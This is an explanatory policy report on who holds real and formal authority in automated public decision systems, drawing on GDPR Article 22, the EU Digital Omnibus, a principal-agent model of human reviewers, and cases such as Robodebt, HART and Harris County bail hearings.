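# Who Decides in Automated Decision Systems: Power Between Deployers, Human Reviewers and Affected People

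## Who takes part in an automated decision, and what final authority means

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to a human. Welfare offices use such systems to check claims, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, employers to sort applications, delivery platforms to assign work, and health insurers to approve or refuse treatment. Some use machine learning, and others apply fixed rules written by people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). That seems right, since a refusal has the same effect on a claimant either way.

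Four parties take part in an automated decision. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system, chooses its purpose and employs the people who check its output. The developer builds or sells the system, unless the deployer has built its own. The reviewer sees the recommendation in an individual case and may accept or change it. The affected person is the one the decision is about. How much each party controls is easier to see by following a single case than by reading an organisation chart.

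### One job seeker, from the aim to the appeal

A public employment service has fewer training places than job seekers who could use one. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances of finding work and recommends who should get a place, and caseworkers may change the recommendation. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, modelled on employment-service algorithms that other researchers had described. In this report's fictional version, 10,000 people register with the service in a year, and the budget covers 3,000 places. One of the 10,000 is a 51-year-old bookkeeper who lost her job in the spring and looks after her father.

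Her case begins before she registers, when the service chooses an aim. Within the mandate and budget that parliament and the ministry have given it, management can try to bring down the unemployment rate as fast as possible, help the people who are furthest from a job, or narrow the gap between men and women. Who gets the 3,000 places depends on which aim it chooses. Management also decides what the algorithm will predict, in this case the chance of finding a job within three months. That figure is easy to get from old records, but it is a poor guide to how much a course would help. Someone with an 80 per cent chance may gain nothing from training, and of two people at 20 per cent, a course may raise one person's chance to 50 per cent and leave the other's unchanged. Caseworkers and job seekers take no part in this choice.

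The developer, here a software company, then trains the algorithm on the records of past job seekers. The company proposes which facts to use (age, gender, education, earlier jobs and care duties), and the service approves the list. The bookkeeper fills in the form. She can correct a mistake in it if she finds it, but she cannot add a fact that the form has no box for. For example, she found a day-care place for her father last week, but she cannot record this because the form has only a tick box for "care duties".

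The algorithm uses the form to compute her score, a 22 per cent chance of finding a job within three months. Nobody acts at this step, because the old records and the developer's earlier choices already determine the score. Anyone with the same entries gets the same one.

The service uses thresholds to turn scores into recommendations. Management has set them at 25 and 60 per cent, reasoning that people above 60 will find work without help and people below 25 need counselling before a course is useful to them. The band between the thresholds is just wide enough to fill the 3,000 places. The bookkeeper is three points below it. Lowering the bottom threshold to 20 would include her and several hundred others, but management would then have to lower the top threshold to make room for them. Her caseworker has no power to change the thresholds, which management can change for everybody in an afternoon.

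So the recommendation is counselling without a course. The caseworker sees this on a screen that the developer designed to the service's specifications. The screen may show only the recommendation, or it may show the score and the reasons for it. The EDPS wants systems to provide a confidence score and a clear rationale so that the reviewer can judge how much to rely on the output.

The caseworker has fifteen minutes for her review. She hears about the day-care place, concludes that the bookkeeper could start a course on Monday, and may now override the recommendation, that is, make a different decision. Her review is the first point at which facts from outside the form can count, but it can also let in prejudice. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that a reviewer may use information the algorithm lacks either deliberately, as the caseworker does here, or unconsciously, through biases about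 race or gender. Her authority is also limited to the case in front of her. She can give the bookkeeper one of the 3,000 places, but she cannot add another.

The service sends the decision in a letter. The decision is the service's own, and the service has to defend it whether a caseworker wrote the content or only clicked to approve it. If the service refuses the course, the bookkeeper can object to the service, complain to an ombudsman or go to court. This is her first chance to influence the decision other than by supplying information for it. The official who hears her objection can change the result in her case. A court can sometimes strike down the rule behind the result, which would affect everyone below 25 per cent.

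Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the middle of this chain in symbols. Recorded features, X, capture part of a person's full situation, S, and H is the part they leave out. The algorithm turns X into a prediction, P, and P into a recommended treatment, T̃. The strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm. The reviewer, whom they call the practical decision-maker, sees P and T̃, may know some of H, and chooses the treatment the person gets, T. T and S together produce the person's situation in the next period. The day-care place belongs to H, which can influence the treatment only through the reviewer. The job seeker appears in the model as a set of facts and an outcome, and takes no action. This fairly describes most of the process but leaves out the appeal.

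### What holds each party back

The deployer has the widest choice, within the limits of its mandate and budget. An employment service cannot decide to stop helping the unemployed, and it cannot buy 4,000 courses if its budget covers only 3,000. Companies have looser mandates, but they must also satisfy their owners and cover their costs.

The contract limits what the developer can decide. A developer makes many choices that nobody at the service will notice, such as how to treat a two-year gap in someone's employment record. But it builds what the customer orders, and after delivery it changes the system only if the contract provides for that and somebody pays.

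Reviewers work within the time and instructions that the deployer gives them. A caseworker with ninety seconds instead of fifteen minutes will probably not ask about the day-care place. According to the EDPS, reviewers may also hold back from an override because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel too inexpert to challenge a system that works on complex data. There are also many reviewers, and they may use the same freedom in different ways. In the example of Tschiatschek and colleagues, each handles a different region.

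The affected person depends on the outcome. The bookkeeper needs the course, and perhaps the benefit the same office pays, far more than the office needs her, so a right to walk away would be worth little to her. She may not know there is something to object to. The EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has dealt with their case.

### Formal and real authority

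When people ask who has the final say over the bookkeeper's course, they may be asking who has the right to decide or who in fact controls the result. Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make the final decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a British police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. But according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and observers reported that its scores guided whether a suspect was charged or went onto a rehabilitation programme. The officers had the formal authority, but a good part of the real authority seems to have passed to the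 people who had built the tool and set its risk levels.

The example does not fully support the EDPS's conclusion. Officers who follow a recommendation nine times in ten may agree with it nine times in ten, and the EDPS gives no figure for how often they followed it against their own judgement. If the same officers would have followed the opposite recommendation just as readily, they had discretion, the freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules, but did not use it. Otherwise, they were making the decisions themselves and usually reached the outcome the tool recommended.

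Real authority can also shift to the reviewer. Suppose the employment service forbids all overrides. A caseworker who has learned how the score works can still untick "care duties" on the bookkeeper's form, which raises the score from 22 to 31. The caseworker has then made the decision, although on paper it follows from thresholds that management set.

### Three arrangements

Deployers can combine software and people in three basic ways, which differ in whether and when a human looks at the case.

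In the simplest arrangement, the system decides. The bookkeeper's form scores below 25, and the letter goes out without anyone having read it. The grading of British school exams in 2020 came close to this. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades using each school's past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

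Alternatively, the system recommends and a person decides, as in the job-seeker example and HART. A caseworker reviews every file, so the service pays for 10,000 reviews a year, most of which will confirm the algorithm's recommendation.

In the remaining arrangement, the system decides and a person reviews the decision on request. The bookkeeper's refusal goes out automatically, with a line at the bottom saying she can ask for a person to look at it. If 300 people ask, the service has time to spend an hour on each case. But the 9,700 who do not ask get no human review, and they will include people who did not understand the letter or who assumed that the computer must be right.

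The first two arrangements are not always distinct. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process to be in effect automated, and the paper uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for this. The EDPS does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision-maker, and says that it is not interpreting the law. It advises deployers to presume that the system is running on its own where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and to organise oversight accordingly.

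### What the law attaches to the difference

Legislators have good reasons to care which arrangement a deployer has chosen. A person can listen to an explanation, consider a fact the form has no box for, and later account for what she did, while a program that issues refusals can do none of this. If the program contains an error, it will repeat the error in every similar case.

The best-known rule on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban, which would mean that deployers may not take such decisions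 even if nobody objects.

The ban exempts solely automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When relying on the contract or consent exception, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself include suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

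The article generally forbids fully automating important decisions. Where it makes an exception for contract or consent, it requires roughly the third arrangement, with a human available on request. The second arrangement falls outside the article as long as the human involvement is genuine, so an employment service that keeps its caseworkers needs no exception. One that wanted to drop them would normally need a statute, because it has no contract with job seekers and consent from someone who needs the benefit is hardly freely given.

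The word "solely" therefore gives deployers a reason to put a person at the end of the process, and makes the quality of that person's work a legal question. Regulators and courts have developed tests for which reviewers count. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if others draw strongly on it.

Article 22 had not changed as of late November 2026, but it may still change. The European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that reopens several of the EU's digital laws. AK Europa and the digital rights network EDRi (2026), which both oppose the proposal, read it as a move away from the general ban. The contract exception is also in dispute. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi's policy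 officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal argued that the Commission's version would let a company justify automation simply by designing its service around it.

The member states have been less enthusiastic than the Commission about changing Article 22. Their first draft, in early 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. The Council of the EU's working paper of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition with its limited exemptions. But it made a concession on contracts, in an explanatory recital clarifying that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would remove an awkward objection for a bank that wants to approve loans by software, but would change nothing for the bookkeeper.

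On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, but this draft does not bind the Parliament. The negotiations had still not started by 24 November, according to the latest account, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Reports that the EU has already passed the omnibus probably refer to its AI part, which passed separately on 29 June, according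 to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### Four views of who should decide

The law specifies when a human must take part in an automated decision, but not who should have final authority. One view gives it to the deployer, which has the mandate, pays for the services and can apply a single policy to thousands of decisions. Another gives it to the reviewer, who meets the affected person and can act on facts the form omits. A third would give the affected person rights to refuse an automated decision and to contest it, because she has to live with the result. Some think all of these come too late, because whoever decides whether to adopt a system, and sets its aim and thresholds, has settled most cases before a caseworker opens the first file.

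## The case for final authority with the deployer

The argument for the deployer begins with its mandate. A public employment service works under a statute and spends money that parliament has approved, and its minister can lose office if voters dislike the results. A caseworker has no such mandate. If she gives courses mainly to people under 30 because they have more working years ahead of them, she has set an age policy that nobody voted for and few people will notice. Tschiatschek and colleagues accept this argument for aims, holding that only the strategic decision-maker, here the management of the service, should have the power to set long-term goals.

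A company has a weaker mandate. A bank's owners bear the loss when borrowers default, which gives the bank a good claim to decide how much risk it takes. But loan applicants never chose the owners, and the bank has only as much authority over them as the law allows.

### Treating like cases alike

A deployer can apply one rule to everybody, which is hard for reviewers who work separately. Bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, show how much reviewers can differ. Magistrates there decide whether a defendant goes free on a personal bond or must put up cash. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 such cases and 21 magistrates. In similar cases, a single magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Two of them disagreed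 in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

The researchers matched cases using court records, which omit much of what a magistrate hears, so some of the "similar" cases were probably different. But this problem also affects comparisons between decisions by the same magistrate, so it cannot easily explain why agreement falls by about 20 points when the magistrate changes.

The study also found that most magistrates follow a rule simple enough to write down. For 17 of the 21, a small decision tree using facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations reproduced at least 85 per cent of decisions, excluding cases that fitted no simple rule. Discretion in these hearings therefore looks much like each magistrate applying a private formula. If officials are going to apply a formula anyway, it seems better that they all apply one that the county has chosen and published.

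The cases left aside, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions, are a problem for this argument. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a recording error, a charge from outside the county or a detail from the hearing that the data lacked. A county-wide formula would have lacked the same information. They do not propose replacing the magistrates, and they want a person available when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual. Their results support a common rule for ordinary cases but give little support for banning departures from it.

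A common rule also allows outsiders to hold the deployer to it. The employment service's 25 per cent threshold may be bad, but an association of job seekers can find out about it, show whom it excludes and demand a lower one. It can hardly do this with the habits of 200 caseworkers, some of whom could not explain how they decide.

### From the counter to the system

Governments began moving decisions away from caseworkers long before machine learning. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucracy" for the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal directly with the public. They have so much discretion that their choices in individual cases add up to the policy that people experience.

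In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) used student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers were changing officials' work in the Netherlands. At first, in what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handled each case, but through a screen that led them from one question to the next. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the ordinary case from start to finish. The remaining staff build and manage the system or answer questions from the public.

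Automation moves discretion from officials at the counter to the lawyers, designers and programmers who turn a statute into code. Their definition of "income" or "living with parents" applies to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in equal treatment, but also a danger that designers would acquire power without the controls that had developed for officials. Supporters of the deployer mostly welcome the change, because management can supervise one design team more easily than officials at hundreds of counters. Whether anyone supervises management is a separate question, which belongs to the debate on how organisations adopt systems.

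### What reviewers can do to the deployer's aims

The model of Tschiatschek and colleagues, in which the deployer picks the algorithm and reviewers pick the treatments, is a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party acts for another but has aims or information of its own. The deployer wants the algorithm A with the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

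Here g is the main objective, such as the number of people in work. Each ρ is a statistic about society that the deployer cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight the deployer gives to that statistic. Choosing the weights is a choice of values, because a service that sets the weight on women's unemployment at zero has decided that only the total number in work matters.

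The first of the paper's two observations is that a deployer with unconstrained reviewers has no control over the values realised. This is almost true by definition, because if caseworkers may change any recommendation, the final treatments can be anything, whichever algorithm the service bought.

The second observation is that a deployer that ignores what its reviewers will do can choose the wrong algorithm, even when reviewers may change only a limited share, ε, of the recommendations. The proof constructs such a case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose algorithm 1 is right about 80 per cent of job seekers and algorithm 2 about 78 per cent, and caseworkers may change 5 per cent of the recommendations. Caseworkers cannot detect algorithm 1's mistakes, so its accuracy stays at 80 per cent. Algorithm 2's mistakes are obvious to anyone who meets the person, so caseworkers correct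 as many as they may, and accuracy rises to 83 per cent. Managers who looked only at the test results would buy algorithm 1.

The proof is sound, but it supports the deployer's authority less than it may seem to, because the reviewers in it improve the result and the best outcome cannot be achieved without them. A deployer should therefore know how its reviewers behave before it buys an algorithm.

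Usually it will not know. For this situation the paper suggests a worst-case rule:

A* = arg max over A of [ min over π in Π(A) of F(π) ]

For each algorithm, the deployer considers all the treatment policies that reviewers could bring about and finds the one that would serve its aims worst. It then picks the algorithm whose worst result is least bad.

Another invented example illustrates the rule. The employment service has 10,000 job seekers and 3,000 course places, and it counts how many people find work because of a course. Algorithm A finds 250 people whose chance of a job rises by 80 percentage points if they take a course, and 2,750 whose chance rises by 40. This produces 200 plus 1,100 jobs, or 1,300. Algorithm B finds 3,000 people who each gain 42 points, which produces 1,260 jobs. Caseworkers may change 5 per cent of the 10,000 recommendations, or 500. Because the number of places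 is fixed, giving one person a place means taking it from another, so 500 changes amount to 250 swaps. In the worst case, the caseworkers take places from the 250 people who would gain most and give them to people who would gain nothing.

| Jobs gained (invented numbers) | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 1,300 | 1,260 |
| Worst possible overrides | 1,100 | 1,155 |

The rule selects B. Algorithm A depends heavily on a small group, and the service loses 200 jobs if that group loses its places. Under B, the service loses only 105 jobs from the same number of swaps.

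This caution means 40 fewer jobs whenever the caseworkers leave the recommendations alone, and it guards against an unrealistic case in which they deliberately reject the best candidates. The rule also favors fewer overrides. If the service banned them, it could go back to algorithm A and be sure of 1,300 jobs. Taking options away from reviewers can never make the worst case worse, because the rule counts the harm that overrides might do but not the good. A deployer can therefore use the rule to choose an algorithm once it has settled how much freedom its reviewers have, but not to decide how much they should have. That depends on whether real overrides improve decisions, which has to be tested through experiments and field studies.

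### Why separate offices can miss a common aim

The model contains a better argument for central authority, which holds even if every caseworker is competent and loyal. Some aims concern the whole population, and an office that sees only its own region cannot tell whether the country is meeting them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the service wants men and women to have the same chance of a course. The northern office has 1,000 women, 4,000 men and 2,000 places. The southern office has 4,000 women, 1,000 men and 1,000 places. Each office treats the sexes equally, so 40 per cent of both men and women get a course in the north, and 20 per cent in the south. Nationally, 24 per cent of women (1,200 of 5,000) and 36 per cent of men (1,800 of 5,000) get one, a gap of 12 points even though both offices did what management asked.

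This gap is visible only to someone with the national figures, and closing it, for instance by moving places south, takes authority over both offices. Caseworkers could still make the individual decisions. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving reviewers running statistics on all reviewers' decisions, with advice on how to use the figures. They also want clear limits on what reviewers may change, and a careful look at the reasons when someone often overrides the algorithm.

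### A simulation with house prices

The paper tests these ideas in a simulation, using a well-known set of 506 records on housing in the Boston area, each with 13 features. The researchers turned house prices into a yes-or-no question, whether a record lies above or below the median. They treated two features as sensitive, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. Their algorithm was a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes, with a penalty for unfairness. Training maximises

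Σ log p(y | x, θ) − w₁ρ₁ − w₂ρ₂

The first term rewards the model for fitting the known answers. Each ρ measures how much the records the model classifies as "yes" differ from the average record on a sensitive feature. The deployer's weights were 0.5 for the proportion of Black residents and 0.25 for the tax rate.

In the first experiment, a second classifier with different weights represented the reviewers. The researchers found a wide range of weights that would change the decision in no more than 1 per cent of cases, about five of the 506 records. They conclude that reviewers who change very few decisions can blur the deployer's values and so take over some of its power.

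The result also has a less alarming interpretation. If very different weights lead to the same decision in 99 per cent of cases, the choice of weights made little difference to most records. A deployer that loses control over its weights in this sense may still get nearly all the decisions it wanted. The loss can still be harmful, because a few extreme records can shift an average, but the 1 per cent figure alone does not show that reviewers changed much.

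The second experiment gives more reason to worry about relying on expert reviewers. The researchers corrected more and more of the algorithm's decisions to match the true answers in the data, choosing the corrections at random and averaging over 1,000 runs. The fairness statistics got worse as the corrections increased, which they attribute to bias in the data. In an employment service, a caseworker who knows from long experience who usually finds work would have a similar effect. Her corrections would match past outcomes and so undo management's attempt to change the pattern.

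The third experiment split the records into two groups by the proportion of Black residents, as if each group had its own office. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the data, tested on the rest, and compared the penalties of three strategies, where lower is better. In the first, one policy pursued the deployer's aims for everyone. In the second, local reviewers corrected a share of decisions to match the true answers. In the third, local reviewers understood the deployer's aims and pursued them within their own group.

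| Strategy | Penalty, proportion of Black residents | Penalty, tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global policy | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local corrections to the true answer | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Local pursuit of the deployer's aims | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The figures do not support Tschiatschek and colleagues' description of the global policy as the best trade-off between goals and values. With the two penalties weighted as in the earlier experiments, at 0.5 and 0.25, the global policy has a total of 4.18 and the local strategy with the same aims has 3.94. The local strategy is also slightly more accurate. Given the standard errors, these differences could all be due to chance.

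The low accuracies are a bigger problem. Because the researchers split the records at the median, a coin toss would be right about half the time, so 0.45 is worse than chance and 0.55 is barely better. We can learn little about systems that predict well by comparing strategies that hardly predict anything. The simulation also had no human reviewers, only classifiers and random corrections. The researchers used housing data because most public data sets on employment contain no information about individuals, and the one exception they found was poorly documented. The simulation illustrates how a conflict between deployer and reviewers could arise, but not how often one does or how serious it is. The regional argument is stronger because it needs only arithmetic.

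### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows what can happen when a deployer with a strong mandate removes the reviewers. It began as a pilot in 2015, and the Department of Human Services ran it in several versions until late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds figures for the year. Before Robodebt, the department compared the two records and picked the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year according to the report's account in Barnold Law (2023). A compliance officer then looked at each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

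Under Robodebt, the system divided a person's income for the year or the employment period evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department asked her to explain. If she did not answer, or the department did not accept her explanation, it raised a debt. For example, a hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the whole year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefit without reporting it.

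The department planned to apply this process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later added more years. Its aim was to reduce "and preferably" remove human involvement on its side, according to the Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department largely succeeded, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the report's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase.

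The burden of proof also shifted. Austaxpolicy explains that the welfare agency was legally required to prove a debt, and had previously done so with payslips or with employers' records that it could demand by law. Now recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled employers to produce the same information. In one court case, the department used this power only after the applicant had sued, according to her submissions on Victoria Legal Aid's website.

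The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

This is awkward for each of the arguments for the deployer, including the argument from its mandate. Parliament had tied benefits to fortnightly income, and in 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had warned that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with it. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging explicitly and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's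 *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the other department while the proposal was being drafted, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. A department can hardly claim to be carrying out ministers' wishes if it hides the central feature of a scheme from them when they approve it.

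The scheme consistently applied the same arithmetic to everyone, which meant it treated people with steady jobs and people with irregular ones as if they were alike. The department's own analysis in 2014 had shown that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the figure officials had calculated by hand. Compliance officers might have made various mistakes, but they would not have made the same one several hundred thousand times.

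Holding the deployer to a stated policy was difficult because the public statements concealed the policy that mattered. Critics openly attacked the averaging in early 2017, and ministers maintained that the system had not changed.

### Limits on the deployer, or discretion for reviewers?

A supporter of deployer authority can accept all this and still deny that it justifies discretion in individual cases. Robodebt broke the law, so the remedy is to make deployers obey it. The Royal Commission's proposals on automation mostly take this form. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated systems. To protect Cabinet, it wanted new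 policy proposals to state whether they need a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question. None of these proposals would let an official depart from a lawful rule because she thinks the result is unfair.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because the old compliance officers were finding facts rather than exercising discretion. Once an officer obtains the payslips and works out what a student earned in each fortnight, the law determines the result. The department mainly removed this fact-finding. A rule could restore it, for example by forbidding any debt not based on fortnightly pay records, and would bind both the deployer and the officer.

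But limits need someone to enforce them, and Australia already had several bodies for that purpose. The Commission named the Ombudsman, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the Information Commissioner and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and found that none had hindered the scheme's continuation. In April 2017, after officials had misled his office, the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law.

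Progress since the inquiry has been uneven. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, which now runs the payments. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily in April 2026, the legal framework and the audit body still did not exist, and reviewers in newer programmes could only order the system to assess a case again.

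Deployers also need to hear when a rule is failing. In January 2017 a long-serving employee of the welfare agency told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. A summary of her account said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The minister's office received the allegations, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. Officers who notice a faulty rule can then get it changed for everyone, while the decision stays with the deployer.

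## The case for final authority with the human reviewer

Supporters of reviewer authority want a caseworker to be able to change the result in the case she is handling. If she can only report a faulty rule, she may help next year's job seekers, but the current one is still refused. Some supporters argue that she sees facts the data lack, others that justice to an individual takes judgement, and others that certain decisions need a person who answers for them. A machine that predicts better than the reviewer weakens some of these arguments more than others, so it matters which one a supporter relies on.

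### Facts outside the form

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft for organisations that design human review, gives examples of facts that an algorithm misses. A fraud detection system flags a suspiciously large amount, and a person sees at once that somebody misplaced a comma. An address field is blank because the resident has a protected address. A warehouse system marks an employee as underperforming for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment.

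In such cases a score can be accurate on average but wrong for every person it covers. Suppose that 100 job seekers have forms that match the bookkeeper's and all score 22 per cent, but 40 of them have found day care for the relative they look after. Those 40 have a 31 per cent chance of a job, the same as people without care duties, while the other 60 have a 16 per cent chance. The average is 0.4 × 31 + 0.6 × 16 = 22 per cent, which matches the score, although no one in the group has that chance. More training on the same form cannot separate the 40 from the 60, because their entries are identical, but a caseworker can do so by asking whether the relative has day care.

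The service could add a box for day care, but someone has to foresee each fact that needs a box. Data protection law also limits how much information an organisation may collect, especially about health and other sensitive matters, and the Dutch regulator warns that people may find it a burden to be asked for more.

This argument supports giving the caseworker less than final authority. If she is allowed to untick "care duties" on the form, the algorithm will recommend the course and she won't need to override it. She needs final authority only for facts that no entry can express. For example, a local firm may have promised the bookkeeper a job if she learns its payroll software. Somebody has to decide how much that promise is worth, and the algorithm cannot take it into account.

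### Whether the rule fits the case

Sometimes everybody agrees on the facts and the question is whether to apply the rule. Suppose the service bars anyone who dropped out of a course from starting another for two years, so that places go to people who will finish. A man left his last course to nurse his dying wife, and his file records the reason. The rule plainly covers him, but refusing him would not serve its purpose, since nothing suggests he would drop out again.

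The computer scientist Reuben Binns calls the value at stake individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, he argues that this requires human judgement, because an algorithm must treat people alike if their recorded features are alike. The Dutch regulator draws on his work to divide the labour between algorithms, which reflect general patterns, and reviewers, who attend to individual circumstances.

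Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reads Binns's point as applying only to decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis, and accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Checking whether an applicant has the required years of work experience involves no such analysis, and the Dutch regulator accepts leaving it to an algorithm.

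Lipsky saw a paradox in the work of street-level officials, who must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances. Doing more of one means doing less of the other. Green adds, following other scholars, that there is no objectively correct balance. Discretion is also useful because statutes often have vague or conflicting goals, and someone has to work out what they mean for a particular claimant.

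Management can and should write an exception for family illness, as a supporter of the deployer will argue, and the next man in this position will then need no discretion. But there will always be a first person with a problem nobody anticipated, such as a course that closed when its teacher left.

A more serious difficulty is that reviewers often cannot explain their judgement with the precision of an algorithm's score. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, an interviewer thinks an applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the applicant's cover letter a 9. Discretion may also serve the wrong party. In another example, an intermediary for insurers tells both its reviewers and the algorithm's designers not to favour policyholders too often. Individual justice therefore requires a reviewer who is free to consider the affected person's interests,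 and an employer can easily take that freedom away.

### Someone who answers for the decision

The argument from answerability does not depend on what the reviewer knows. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that officials may not hand to an algorithm, however capable it is. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

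Engin and colleagues argue that public authority is legitimate only if someone is responsible for using it and others can sanction, remove or overrule that person. Officials can log and inspect a program's output, but they cannot hold the program responsible. The chain of authority that runs from voters through parliament and the minister must therefore end in a human being. For decisions in the core, Engin and colleagues require that person to take part in making the decision, and do not accept remote supervision or a later check as a substitute.

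They do not claim that people decide better, unlike Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. His objection would no longer apply if a program showed both, but theirs still would.

Engin and colleagues argue that core decisions are the ones for which rules written in advance are inadequate. This is their answer to critics who might say that people already make these decisions when they write the algorithm's rules. They also reject using a second AI system as overseer, because it lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. The objection they take most seriously is that algorithms can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept these advantages but reply that a better output does not settle who is accountable for it.

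Engin and colleagues' answer about rules is convincing for moral judgement that nobody can specify, but much less so for the rest of the core. A coercive decision can follow from a clear rule, such as one that suspends a driving licence at a fixed number of penalty points. They also describe how governments used to secure accountability by making a minister personally responsible for every decision made under her authority. The minister had met hardly any of the officials who made those decisions. It is not obvious why a minister who can answer for 10,000 decisions by caseworkers cannot answer for 10,000 by software.

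Robodebt partly supports giving the human reviewer final authority. Ministers and senior officials were responsible for the scheme throughout, but it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable, so responsibility at the top evidently did not work well enough. A named official who had to sign each debt might have refused, but she might also have signed several hundred a week and then taken the blame for a method that other people chose.

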